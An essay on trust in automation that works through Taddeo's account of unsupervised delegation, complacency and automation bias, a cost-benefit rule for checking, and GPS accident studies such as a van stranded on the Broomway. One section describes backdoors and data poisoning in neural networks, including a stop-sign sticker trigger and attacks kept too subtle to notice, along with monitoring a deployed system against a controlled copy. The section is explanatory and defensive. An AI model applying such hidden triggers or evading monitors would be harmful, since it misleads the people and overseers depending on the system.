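# Trust without supervision: how people come to follow navigation systems and AI recommendations unchecked

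## What it means to trust a machine without supervising it

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers who research trust in automation study how people decide to leave a task to a machine, and how closely they watch the machine afterwards. The machines range from autopilots to phone map apps. On the evening of 14 February 2026, an Amazon delivery driver following a satellite navigation route to Foulness Island in Essex, England, drove onto the Broomway, a six-mile tidal path across mudflats, and had to abandon the van. The driver was unhurt, and a local farmer pulled the van out the next afternoon.

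The driver seems to have relied on the navigation device both to choose the route and to check that it made sense on the ground, though the device could only choose the route. Evidence against the route was available, at least in principle. According to the coastguard's account in CNN's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats* (2026), the Broomway is not for vehicles, people should walk it only with a guide, and the proper way onto the island is through a barrier by a security office. The Independent's *Amazon delivery driver follows sat nav onto ‘deadliest footpath in Britain’* adds that a sign at the site describes the path as unmarked and very hazardous to vehicles. Neither account establishes whether the driver saw the sign, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from automated systems, lists the navigation product as unknown in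 its entry for the event, *Incident 1376*.

### Taddeo's definition

In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo puts that second job at the centre of her account of trust. In her example, which involves no machine, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed for the day. Bob trusts Alice, so he believes her and looks for another shop.

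When Alice tells Bob a shop's opening times, Taddeo argues, Bob's trust is a property of their communication rather than a second relation between them, and it changes how the communication goes. Without trust, Bob would hear the same words and still go to look. With it, Bob (the trustor, in Taddeo's vocabulary) saves two efforts. He does not walk to the shop, because Alice (the trustee) has in effect done that for him, and he does not supervise her by asking how she knows the opening times. Someone who hires a builder and then stands over the work saves the effort of building but not of supervising. Taddeo treats delegation without supervision as the mark of trust.

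An earlier paper, Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), gives the reason for treating trust as a property of a relation. The paper deals mainly with software agents that trade with one another. If P(A, B, g) is buyer A's purchase of a good g from seller B, Taddeo writes trust as T(P(A, B, g)), so that T applies to the purchase. The usual alternative is T(A, B), where A simply trusts B. She objects that this puts no limit on what A trusts B to do, so someone who trusted an eBay seller would also be trusting that seller to be a good lawyer or astronaut. If A trusts B as an honest seller in general, T just applies to every sale between them.

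A navigation device's success in guiding its owner through a thousand towns does not establish that it can tell a road from a path that the sea covers twice a day. Taddeo likewise ties trustworthiness to a particular kind of goal. For example, a program can be trustworthy for collecting data about a customer's purchases but untrustworthy for keeping that data private.

Taddeo's general definition of trust has four conditions: the trustor has a goal, the trustee can perform a task that would achieve it, the trustor chooses to reach the goal through the trustee's work, and the trustor considers the trustee trustworthy. When all four hold, the relation has the property of being advantageous to the trustor, which Taddeo calls trust.

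Taddeo's 2010 paper sets a stricter test for software agents. The agent must select its trustee rationally, by calculating the share of the trustee's past actions that succeeded and comparing it with a threshold. The threshold must be high enough to make delegating a better choice than acting alone. An agent with no record is not trusted, although others may still deal with it. Taddeo compares this situation to the first dealings between Robinson Crusoe and Friday.

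People are less careful than this, and Taddeo allows for it with an example of two bank customers. One has read reviews of her bank, had a good meeting with an employee and seen all her bills paid on time. The other chose a bank without checking anything, and would rather run a high risk than think about it. Both let the bank pay their bills without supervising it, so by her account both trust it, though only the first has good grounds. Saying that drivers are trusting in this sense is therefore not yet a criticism of them.

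Trust also comes in degrees, and the 2010 paper offers a formula for them:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the share of the trustor's available resources (time and energy) spent supervising the trustee or doing the trustee's work, and y is the level of trust. Trust is at its maximum of 1 when x = 0 and falls to 0 at x = 0.5. At x = 1 it is −1, which Taddeo calls distrust, and the trustor either watches everything or takes the job back. The curve falls steeply at first, to about 0.51 at x = 0.1. She allows other odd powers in place of the cube, with higher ones for friendlier surroundings, where the same amount of checking indicates less trust. The paper gives no measurements to support the cube or any other power, so the formula is best read as an illustration of the idea that more supervision means less trust.

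### Trust and reliance

Nine years later, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi distinguished trust from reliance in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (2019). They define trust as delegating a task with no or minimal control over how the trustee performs it, and reliance as delegating with some control, above all the power to stop the task.

Taddeo and colleagues argue that trust in AI that defends computer networks is unwarranted. People ordinarily judge a trustee by its past behaviour and by how much they stand to lose if it behaves differently. But an attacker can plant a backdoor in a neural network, a hidden association that only a particular input triggers. Until that happens, the system behaves exactly as its owners expect, so its record looks the same whether or not the backdoor is there. Taddeo and colleagues conclude that trust is unjustified where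 nobody can assess the probability of good behaviour, however well the system has behaved so far.

They do not conclude that people should stop delegating. They want developers to keep a copy of the system in controlled conditions, put the copy through simulated attacks, and compare the deployed system with it around the clock. A divergence above some threshold raises an alert. This is reliance in a demanding form, and Taddeo and colleagues concede that it may cost too much for ordinary commercial products. (A van driver has a cheaper check available, which is to look through the windscreen.)

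The Broomway case shows an ambiguity in the distinction between trusting a device and merely relying on it. The driver could steer and brake the whole time, and so never lost the power to stop. If that power is enough for control, then everyone who follows a navigation system merely relies on it, and so does nearly everyone who takes advice from a computer. The distinction can't quite be meant to classify them all that way. A brake protects the driver from a bad route only if the driver is also watching for one. It seems better to say that supervision requires both watching how the trustee does the task and being able to correct or stop it, and that a driver who has stopped watching is trusting the device, even if they can still brake.

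Taddeo's distinction does not follow ordinary English very closely. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical paper on trust in AI, points out that people use "trust" and "reliance" more or less interchangeably, so one can trust a bathroom scale and rely on a cardiologist. Other philosophers doubt that machines are proper objects of trust at all. The distinction is therefore a stipulation, but it is useful for studying drivers, pilots or doctors because an observer can often see whether they checked.

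### Why people have to delegate unsupervised, and "trust and forget"

Taddeo thinks that a society where people always supervised each other would barely function. If nobody trusted doctors, teachers or drivers, everyone would spend much of their time and resources supervising other people's work and would neglect their own. Dividing up work saves effort only if the people who hand it over can mostly stop thinking about it. In the 2010 paper, Taddeo takes an example from Plato's *Republic*, where some citizens can study philosophy because they trust others to defend the city.

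Taddeo thinks the same goes for machines. People used to expect that they could rely on digital technologies, and now they expect to be able to trust them, including in hiring and medical diagnosis. Checking each run of a machine learning algorithm would take so much time that there would be little point in using it. But she also thinks a society can have too much trust, because a system in which nobody checks anything may lose all control and coordination and fall apart. She gives no formula for the right amount of trust, which depends on the society, on what people expect from the tasks they delegate, and on the technology.

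Taddeo worries about a pattern she calls "trust and forget". She says digital technologies blend into the surroundings until people no longer notice that they have delegated anything. They remember, and reassess their trust, only when something goes badly wrong, as happened with COMPAS, a program that American courts used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. For a driver, that would usually be too late. Forgetting differs from deciding not to supervise, because someone who decides not to check a reliable service can revisit the decision when circumstances change, say on leaving the main road, while someone who has forgotten that there was a decision cannot.

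She sees some use in design, such as a message telling search engine users that an algorithm picked their results to fit their profile. But she considers such fixes piecemeal and asks for general rules on transparency, human oversight and liability. By 2020 she had become blunter, at least about AI. In an interview for TNW's *Our goal shouldn’t be to build merely ‘trustworthy’ AI* (2020), she called "trust and forget" a dangerous approach to AI because someone can attack and manipulate a system without its user knowing. She asked for monitored, reliable AI instead of the "trustworthy AI" of many official guidelines.

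The 2019 call for constant monitoring is in tension with the 2017 paper, in which supervising every run is unfeasible. Part of the explanation is probably that software does most of the 2019 monitoring. It compares two systems, and people step in when it raises an alert. People then don't have to keep watch themselves, but they do have to trust the software that makes the comparison.

### The vocabulary of not checking

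Psychologists who study automation have their own terms for what goes wrong, and these do not line up neatly with Taddeo's.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes justify. A driver is complacent if their app makes a mistake most days and they have not looked at a road sign for an hour. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of experiments, finds that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A delivery driver who is steering, watching traffic and looking for house numbers is presumably in that position for much of the working day.

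Automation bias means giving an automated output too much weight and discounting information that contradicts it. A driver shows this bias when they pass a "road closed" sign because the app shows the road as open.

The resulting errors come in two kinds. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a navigation app gives no warning of a low bridge and the driver of a tall van does not look out for one. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the app the wrong way up a one-way street. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use this division to separate complacency from automation bias. They look at the first failure after a run of correct operation, and treat missing advice as the test of complacency and incorrect advice as the trigger for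 automation bias.

The pairing holds less neatly outside a laboratory. Driving onto the Broomway was an error of commission because the driver acted on a bad route. If the driver read the sign and kept going, the cause was automation bias, but a driver who never looked for a sign may have been complacent.

Calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. A driver's trust is well calibrated if they let the app choose among motorways, where it rarely errs, but check every turn on farm tracks, where it often does. People can also trust a system too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call it misuse when people depend on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject its capabilities. Deleting a good app after one bad detour is disuse. Lee and See add that dependence on automation is usually a matter of degree, which agrees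 with Taddeo's sliding scale.

Trust and complacency can both look like a person who isn't checking. Trust is a way of delegating that may be perfectly justified, whereas complacency is behaviour that falls short of what the situation requires. A commuter who follows an app unsupervised along familiar streets, risking at most ten lost minutes, trusts it without being complacent. A driver who follows a route across tidal sand and glances at the road ahead only now and then is complacent, but does not fully trust the device, because the driver is still supervising it to some extent. The psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues make a related distinction between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

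Someone who doesn't check a system isn't necessarily complacent. That also depends on how often the system goes wrong in similar conditions and how much harm a mistake could do. In the Broomway case, a mistake could have been fatal, since parish records attribute about a hundred deaths to the path. But the press accounts don't give an error rate for the driver's navigation system or report how often the driver had checked its routes before that evening.

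## When unsupervised trust is justified, and objections to the definition

Taddeo's definition of trust covers both a driver who sensibly leaves a route unchecked and one who does so recklessly. Telling them apart requires a standard for when it is reasonable to stop supervising. The 2019 paper by Taddeo and colleagues provides one that weighs how likely the trustee is to behave as expected against what the trustor stands to lose if it doesn't.

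### Delegating to AI without trusting it

In cybersecurity, nobody can assess the probability, partly because attackers can corrupt a system that learns from data by changing only a little of the data. In one study that Taddeo and colleagues cite, adding 8% of false data to a drug-dosing system changed the doses of half the patients by about 75%. In another, researchers planted a backdoor by training a network on pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The network then misread any stop sign with that sticker. A careful attacker can also get what they want while keeping the change in behaviour too small for anyone to notice.

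A clean record can hide tampering that has already happened, and it doesn't predict how the system will perform under a future attack. Testing in advance can't predict this either, because there are far too many possible altered inputs to try. An image classifier, for instance, can misclassify an image because of pixel changes that no person would see.

Taddeo and colleagues still think AI can spot anomalies and defeat some attacks without human help. That matters when attacks are quick, and they cite a Microsoft study that found 60% of attacks in 2018 lasted less than an hour. So they would delegate the task to AI, but under supervision. They also want suppliers of critical systems to build the models and collect the data themselves, and to train the models against simulated attacks. Both measures should make failures less likely, while constant monitoring makes it more likely that somebody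 catches any that occur.

One could object that the same reasoning would forbid trusting employees, since a spy on the staff also behaves perfectly until the day it matters. Taddeo and colleagues could reply that employers can find out more about people than about neural networks, and that organisations with a lot to lose do supervise their staff. Their argument has less force for a delivery driver, because hardly anyone is trying to corrupt the driver's map, and its mistakes mostly have ordinary causes, such as somebody entering a track as a road. Somebody could in principle measure how often such mistakes occur.

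### A rule for when to check

Given a frequency, the 2019 test turns into simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an instruction contains a dangerous error, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of the check. A driver who doesn't check loses p × L on average. A driver who checks pays c every time, and still loses L when there is an error and the check misses it, so the average loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when

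p × d × L > c

Suppose one instruction in 100,000 would send the driver into danger, a check catches nine in ten of these errors, and acting on one does 1,000,000 units of harm, on a scale that also measures the driver's time and trouble. A check then prevents 0.00001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9 units of harm on average. A glance at the road ahead takes far less than 9 units of time and trouble, so the driver should glance every time. Telephoning the road authority takes 20 units, so telephoning before every turn would waste effort.

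The answer is sensitive to p. With the other numbers unchanged, the telephone call becomes worth making once p rises above 1 in 45,000. On a farm track near the sea, p might be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would make a check worth 900 units and the call clearly worthwhile. So a driver who was right to trust the device all day can be wrong to keep trusting it for the last half mile. The driver only needs to notice that p has changed, not know its exact new value.

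It's easy to overlook d, but a check that can't catch the error is worth nothing, however serious the error is. A glance will reveal a fallen tree but may not reveal that a firm-looking surface will flood in two hours. This is also why Taddeo and colleagues ask for more than a person reading through the AI's output. If an attack changes the system's behaviour too little for a person to notice, d is close to zero for that person.

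In Taddeo's terms, trust is justified when every available check is more trouble than it is worth. This is almost never completely true for a driver, because looking through the windscreen takes so little effort. But it is often true for things that looking can't reveal, such as whether another route would have been four minutes faster, so the driver may as well believe the device about those.

The arithmetic assumes that an error does no harm once the driver catches it, and that a check never turns the driver back from a good road. It uses averages, which may not satisfy someone whose L is their own death. It also adds the burden of checking to the losses from errors as if both fell on one person. A delivery driver on a tight schedule loses time with each check, while the employer pays for much of the damage to the van, so the driver may check too little from the employer's point of view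 even with a correct understanding of the odds.

### What a faultless record shows

Drivers don't know p, but they have a record, usually of many instructions that turned out fine. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n faultless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. At any higher failure rate, such a run would be even less likely. So from 3,000 faultless instructions, a driver can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1 in 1,000.

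That is much weaker than it feels. A driver who gets 150 instructions a day reaches 3,000 in 20 working days, and by then the device will seem about as dependable as the steering wheel. Lowering the limit to the example's 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 faultless instructions, or about eight years of working days at the same pace.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an upper limit on p, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate. Suppose a driver began by treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 correct instructions, that driver should put the chance of an error in the next one at about 1 in 3,000, which makes a check worth about 300 units. Most drivers can do better, because they know that many other people use the same maps. A map company with records of millions of journeys could set a far lower limit than any one driver.

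But the calculation also assumes that the next instruction resembles the earlier ones. If the 3,000 instructions came from main roads and housing estates, they are very weak evidence about tidal paths, and pooling other people's journeys doesn't help much if those people were on main roads too. Earlier instructions may also be a poor guide after an update to the map or software. The rule of three also exposes a weakness in Taddeo's 2010 test for software agents, in which the agent compares the trustee's share of successes with a threshold. Three successes out of three and 3,000 out of 3,000 both give a share of 100%, so an agent that looked only at the share would have no reason to prefer the longer record.

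### Moray's objection

If p is so hard to determine, it isn't clear that anyone can call a driver complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to complacency research in general, arguing that nobody can diagnose complacency without first establishing how often the person should have checked. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. A person watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears.

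An operator who monitors ten dials, checking a different one each second, will miss about half of the faults that show for only five seconds, and there may be no better schedule. Calling this operator complacent would blame them for being unable to watch every dial at once.

The objection is a good one, especially against accident stories, in which people infer inattention from the disaster itself. Experimenters can partly answer it because they set the error rate and can calculate how much checking it calls for. Outside the laboratory, it is only sometimes possible to show that a person checked too little, but this doesn't require knowing the exact right amount. Suppose a glance takes 0.01 units and, with the other numbers from the example, catches only 9 errors in 100. Glancing is still worthwhile whenever p is above about 1 in 9 million, so a driver who never looks where the device is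 sending them is complacent on almost any believable figures.

Moray's point is harder to escape when checking is difficult. Whether a driver should have stopped and phoned somebody depends on numbers that no one has, and on what c includes. A driver who studies the map on a phone looks away from the traffic, and that risk may outweigh the error they are looking for.

### Can control increase trust?

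The rule treats a check as something to weigh against the trouble it causes, and Taddeo's formula treats supervision as the opposite of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, accept the opposition only for a narrow kind of trust, trust in the other party's own competence and willingness. Depending on somebody usually takes more than that. Guarantees and inspections can supply the rest, and Castelfranchi and Falcone call the total "global trust". A homeowner with doubts about a builder, for example, may hire him only because a surveyor will inspect the work.

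They also think that control can increase trust in the narrow sense. Some control influences the trustee beforehand, to prevent mistakes, and some limits the damage after a mistake. A builder who expects the surveyor on Friday may lay the bricks more carefully, which gives the homeowner a reason to think better of his bricklaying. Control can also make the trustee less reliable, and it always requires some new trust, for instance in the surveyor.

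A driver who obeys a navigation system while watching the road is exercising the damage-limiting kind of control. On this view, watching needn't be a sign of distrust, because it may be what makes the driver willing to follow the device through a strange city. The other kind of control doesn't work on a device, because a device performs no better when someone is watching, but it can work on the company behind the device. If drivers report a wrong road and the company corrects the map, later routes will be better and later drivers will have more reason to follow them unchecked.

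This disagreement with Taddeo is partly about words and partly about time. Her "trust" is close to their narrow trust, and what she calls reliance looks like narrow trust combined with control. Her formula gives the level of trust at one moment, when more checking does mean less trust. Over several months, though, a driver who checks 200 routes and finds nothing wrong will probably check fewer of the next 200. Both claims can be true, but by the rule of three, 200 routes without an error show only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

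Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) raises a different objection against economists, which applies equally to the checking rule. They argue that trust is a structure of beliefs about the trustee, and that reducing it to a single number loses most of what matters. They imagine an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is to be accompanied by a young man who goes to school with his son. Mr Brown asks his son about the young man's education, character and morals, rather than for the probability of an assault, and he doesn't care about the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. Someone who had only the probability couldn't explain why only some of these facts are relevant.

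They also point out that doubts about a trustee's competence and doubts about their willingness can lead to the same estimate of failure but call for different precautions. Similarly, a driver should be wary of new roads if the device's map is old, but should look out for low bridges if the device treats a van as a car. An overall failure rate of "1 in 100,000" doesn't tell the driver which precaution to take.

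This seems right, but it is a reason to use the rule carefully rather than drop it. p and d ought to come from the driver's beliefs about how the device works, and those beliefs also show where p is likely to jump. After all the questions about character, Mr Brown still has to decide whether his daughter may go. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves hold that trust comes in degrees but the decision to delegate is yes or no. It depends on whether the trust is sufficient, and how much is sufficient depends partly on the person's appetite for risk.

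Castelfranchi and Falcone's view separates cases that Taddeo's formula treats alike. A driver whose employer requires a tap on the screen to confirm every turn may tap each time without ever having doubted the device. Castelfranchi and Falcone could say that this driver trusts it completely, whereas the formula gives a lower figure because it counts the effort spent on supervision. Taddeo could answer that tapping without looking isn't supervision. But if the driver does look, because the employer insists, the behaviour doesn't reflect the driver's belief in the device, and an observer who sees only the behaviour will underestimate that belief.

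### Betrayal, and why some philosophers reserve trust for people

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, starts from the fact that people can't always guard what matters to them. She can't watch over her stamp collection at all times or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she has to leave them with others, presumably others she trusts. So far this sounds like Taddeo. But Baier holds that people can trust only other people, and that towards objects they can have at most what she calls mere reliance. (Her "reliance" means depending on something, whether or not one keeps an eye on it, so it differs from Taddeo's.)

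In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains the distinction with a colleague who walks past his door every day at five to noon. If Nguyen started to treat this as his signal to go and teach, and one day the colleague didn't appear, he might be disappointed but would have no complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot, Nguyen would feel betrayed. For Baier, the possibility of betrayal is the sign of trust. In her account, people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill towards them, and feel betrayed when they discover there was none.

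Later philosophers kept the test but explained it differently. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for being professional without expecting goodwill. For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats someone's counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone involves expecting them to meet a commitment they have. A navigation device has no goodwill or commitments, and it doesn't respond to being counted on. On all of these views, a driver who obeys it merely relies on it, so a driver it leads into the sea has been unlucky or careless rather than betrayed.

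*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that AI systems can't be trustworthy because trustworthiness requires the right motives or obligations, and AI systems have neither. On this argument, they can't be untrustworthy either, and calling them one or the other would be like giving numbers a colour. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on such grounds.

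Under Baier's distinction, a driver who looks at every sign and a driver who looks at none both merely rely on the device, so the distinction doesn't separate drivers who check from drivers who don't. Taddeo's distinction does separate them, because it concerns who is watching. The two can coexist, since Baier's concerns a different question, whom one may resent.

Motives still matter in practice. A human guide who sees a visitor walking towards soft mud will usually shout, and may take more care after noticing that the visitor has stopped paying attention. An ordinary navigation device does neither, and gives its next instruction in the same voice whether the driver is alert or half asleep. Someone who relaxes with a device as they would with a guide is counting on a second safeguard that isn't there. In terms of the rule, a human trustee's motives help to keep p low, so this person has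 probably underestimated p for the device.

One objection is that the driver may be trusting the company rather than the navigation system. Nguyen discusses a similar suggestion from Sanford Goldberg, that people hold designers to account when their products fail, so they feel betrayed by the manufacturer. This fits a driver who writes an angry letter about a map, but Nguyen doubts that it covers every case. The makers of some systems no longer fully understand or control them, and even with simple things, people often need to know about the particular object. A climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not whether the manufacturer had good intentions.

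### Trust as not asking

Nguyen himself thinks there are at least two kinds of trust, one of which people can place in objects. Trusting something in this sense means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do its job. For example, he walks on a pavement while thinking of other things, but on a muddy field full of gopher holes he tests each step and doesn't trust the mud even when he commits his weight to it. He argues that people also speak of being betrayed by objects, and quotes an earthquake survivor who called the ground's behaviour "the ultimate treachery".

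He builds the attitude from two dispositions. Someone who trusts a calendar app is disposed to accept at once that there is a meeting at three, and to brush off doubts about whether to accept it. This trust can give way, but only for a stronger reason than would ordinarily count as evidence against the app. It can also survive an exception. Someone might catch a friend in one mistake about the cast of an old film and still believe everything else the friend says about films. Trust is also compatible with doubt in general. A researcher who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she doesn't question what she had for breakfast.

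Such an attitude is justified because people have limited minds. Nguyen compares it to choosing a restaurant for dinner. Once he has decided, he doesn't reconsider with every small change in his appetite, only if something major happens, such as the restaurant catching fire. Settling some questions leaves room to think about others. It also lets people build outside things into their own activity, so that a phone or a car works almost like a part of the body. Nguyen uses this to explain why people can feel betrayed by objects. He is annoyed when a shelf falls down, but when his car's steering fails, he feels something closer to what people feel when their memory starts to fail.

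On Nguyen's account, a driver who turns left without thinking because the device said "left" trusts the device. Taddeo would often agree, and her worry about "trust and forget" concerns much the same state. They differ over drivers who look at the road but wouldn't let what they see change their minds. Taddeo would count the looking as some supervision, at least if the driver could act on it. Nguyen would say the driver trusts fully, since the driver is still disposed to dismiss doubts. His description fits automation bias well. If a driver sees a warning sign and carries on, the sign may have been too weak a reason to reopen a settled question.

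They also differ over a driver who has been distracted for a mile. Nobody is supervising the device, but the driver would start to question it as soon as something seemed wrong. Nguyen follows Hawley in recognising a neutral state between trust and distrust. He says he trusts pavements and highways, distrusts ice, and is neutral about most hiking paths.

Philosophers have objected to Nguyen that the ground doesn't literally betray anyone. He replies that even a metaphor needs explaining, and that people use this one because their confidence in the ground can be shaken even though they depend on it as much as before. His reply seems fair, and the question of when to check does not depend on whether "betrayal" is the right word.

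A more serious difficulty is how people come to have the attitude. Nguyen describes a method for training climbers in which they climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off, repeatedly, until falling bores them. The method works, and the climbers' confidence is justified because modern ropes don't break in normal use. But the falls themselves are poor evidence. After 100 falls without a break, a climber can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rope fails less than about 3 times in 100, which isn't safe enough to climb on. Climbers would get just as bored with a rope that fails once in 500 falls.

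Drivers go through the same training without choosing to. After thousands of uneventful turns, they stop checking the navigation system, whether or not those turns justify trusting it, and they haven't learned on what kind of road that trust stops being justified. Nguyen accepts that people can trust without good grounds. He says that adopting a conclusion without the reasoning behind it leaves people terrifyingly vulnerable, but he doesn't think creatures with limited minds have another option. It may be sensible to choose in advance what would make us reconsider our trust. A driver could decide, for example, to check the directions whenever they lead onto an unpaved road.

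### A separate notion of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues start from a position close to Taddeo's, which they attribute to Andrea Ferrario and co-authors. On this view, a doctor at first uses a medical AI system while updating beliefs about how well it performs. The doctor begins to trust the system on ceasing to update those beliefs and simply using it. If the doctor also believes that this trust is justified, Ferrario and co-authors call it reflective trust.

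By that standard, a driver who stopped evaluating the device in the first month has trusted it ever since. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from depending on a tool. But they don't think the question has an answer, because philosophers disagree about what "trust" means and which relationships are examples of it, so there are no agreed cases against which to test a definition.

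So they ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. They draw their answer from the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which set out seven requirements. Only one covers accuracy and robustness, while others cover privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. In their example, software that detects skin cancer may match or beat doctors in tests and still do worse on dark skin, because its training images included too few dark-skinned patients. They think that calling the software unreliable misses part of what is wrong, so people need a word for systems that are reliable and also meet ethical standards.

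They propose that trust in AI and trust between people are two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and an ethical component, and both give the person who trusts some assurance when they are vulnerable. When a colleague holds a ladder, the ethical component is the colleague's obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, it is features such as fairness and transparency. Metzinger's objection therefore does not apply, because they do not claim that the software has motives.

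This answers the charge of nonsense, but it is less helpful to a person deciding whether to check. A navigation app could treat all its users fairly, protect their privacy and explain every route, and still show a footpath as a road. Human oversight is also one of the seven requirements, so somebody must keep supervising a system for it to be trustworthy by the guidelines. A person who trusts the system in Taddeo's sense doesn't supervise it, so the two kinds of trust are compatible only if somebody else does, such as the company's staff. A driver could then reasonably stop checking the things that the company checks, provided the driver knows what those are.

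Zanotti and colleagues don't want a separate kind of trust for every machine, and they rule out lifts and thermostats. They think AI is different because it makes consequential decisions with little human guidance, often in ways nobody can follow. They don't discuss navigation, and it isn't clear where it would fall. An old device that computes the shortest path over a stored map is much like a lift, but an app that learns from other people's journeys and reroutes drivers for reasons it doesn't display looks more like AI. A driver who switched from one to the other might not notice the difference, since both give the same kind of directions.

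## News reports of drivers led into danger by navigation systems

There seems to be no official count of accidents that navigation systems contributed to. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues looked for one by contacting police departments and national agencies, including the two main American transport safety agencies. They then used newspaper reports, as public health researchers do for rare events such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

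They searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories published in 2010 or later, and refined their keywords until about 41% of the results were relevant. That gave them 408 articles. Many were opinion columns, and some described the same incident, so two researchers read them all and kept only the most detailed story about each incident, which left 158.

Two members of the team, both with master's degrees in geography or geoinformatics and in computer science, then sorted the stories into categories. They developed the categories on 10 stories and tested them by each coding the same 40 stories separately. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They left a category blank when a story gave too little information. They coded the type of incident, its seriousness, the weather, the road surface,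 the technical cause, whether the driver was local and whether the story mentioned distraction, but they did not code for complacency.

### What the 158 stories contain

Fifty-two people died in these incidents, two of them children. Lin and colleagues give the number of fatal incidents as 45 in their text and 44 in their table. The table is probably right, since its rows add up to the total of 158 incidents and they also use 44 when discussing the paper's limitations. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. The other 91, more than half of the total, led to outcomes such as property damage, trouble with the police or major inconvenience. One group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

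Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In 51 of these, the vehicle hit something other than a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, most often a wall, building or guardrail on a road too narrow for it. Vehicles also often hit low bridges. In 31 incidents people got stranded or stuck, in 25 they made long detours, in 7 they drove a long way on the wrong side of the road, and in 5 they trespassed.

Single-vehicle collisions make up 57% of these crashes, against 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Collisions with walls, buildings, guardrails and overhead bridges account for 42%, against less than 2% in the American sample. Selective reporting may explain some of the difference, because newspapers are more likely to cover a lorry wedged under a bridge than a dented bumper. It probably does not explain all of it, since a navigation system that ignores a lorry's height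 is bound to send some lorries towards low bridges.

The coders could identify a technical cause in about three quarters of the stories:

| Technical cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect facts about a road | 64 |
| Unclear or oversimplified instructions or display | 18 |
| Wrong or unexplained route preference | 18 |
| Choice of a similarly named but wrong destination | 8 |
| Wrong location for an address or place name | 7 |
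| Missing or incorrect roads and other map objects | 5 |

The 64 incidents in the top row are 53% of those with a known cause, or 41% of all 158. Thirty of them involved the physical state of the road, such as its width or surface, and 17 involved the clearance under a bridge. So the map usually included the road, but not the fact that it was unpaved or that a lorry wouldn't fit. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies add new roads faster than they add such details, and should perhaps not route drivers along a road until they have good data on at least its surface and clearance.

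Bad weather makes a missing detail more dangerous. Strandings were unusually common on dirt roads and in severe weather, especially when the two coincided. A medical student from Quebec spent three days on a logging road in the snow, and a British family spent four days on an unsealed road in Australia that heavy rain had turned to mud. The family took the route because they thought the device was showing them a significant shortcut.

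That belief wasn't foolish. Navigation systems are useful partly because they can find good routes that drivers would never have considered, and such routes often look odd at first. A driver who turned back whenever a road looked unpromising would avoid the bad shortcuts but also miss most of the good ones. It is hard to know how bad a road has to look before it counts as evidence against the device.

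### The shortest path through Nevada

A Canadian couple travelling through rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option on their navigation device. The route included a little-maintained road, where they got stranded. The ordeal lasted 49 days, and the husband died.

The owners had asked the device for the shortest route, and the road may well have been on it, so in a sense the device made no mistake. They apparently didn't know that it calculated the route without checking whether their vehicle could get through. Lin and colleagues count this among the 18 incidents caused by route preferences, and argue that a device offering such a choice should at least warn that one of the options may cross unsafe country.

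Before the trip, the couple could have compared the shortest route with the fastest one in a minute, and a large difference between them would have been a reason to look at a map. On the road, they could presumably see the surface gradually getting worse, but each further mile also made turning back harder. A driver in that position may never reach a point where going on looks like the wrong decision.

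Lin and colleagues don't record what the couple discussed, whether they doubted the route or whether they tried to turn round. They could have worried about the route for hours and still got stuck. So the case is good evidence that drivers need to know what a route option doesn't take into account, but much weaker evidence that this couple followed the route without thinking.

### A right turn onto the railway

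Another driver, travelling at night, reached a place where a motorway ramp ran directly beside a railway track. The device gave an instruction to turn right, and the driver turned onto the track. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, but the driver survived by jumping out.

The instruction was correct, but it did not distinguish between two openings a few metres apart. It is easy to choose the wrong one in the dark, and trust wasn't really the problem, because the driver would have had the same trouble with a passenger who said "turn right here". To check at the turn, the driver would have had to slow down for a few seconds, perhaps with traffic behind.

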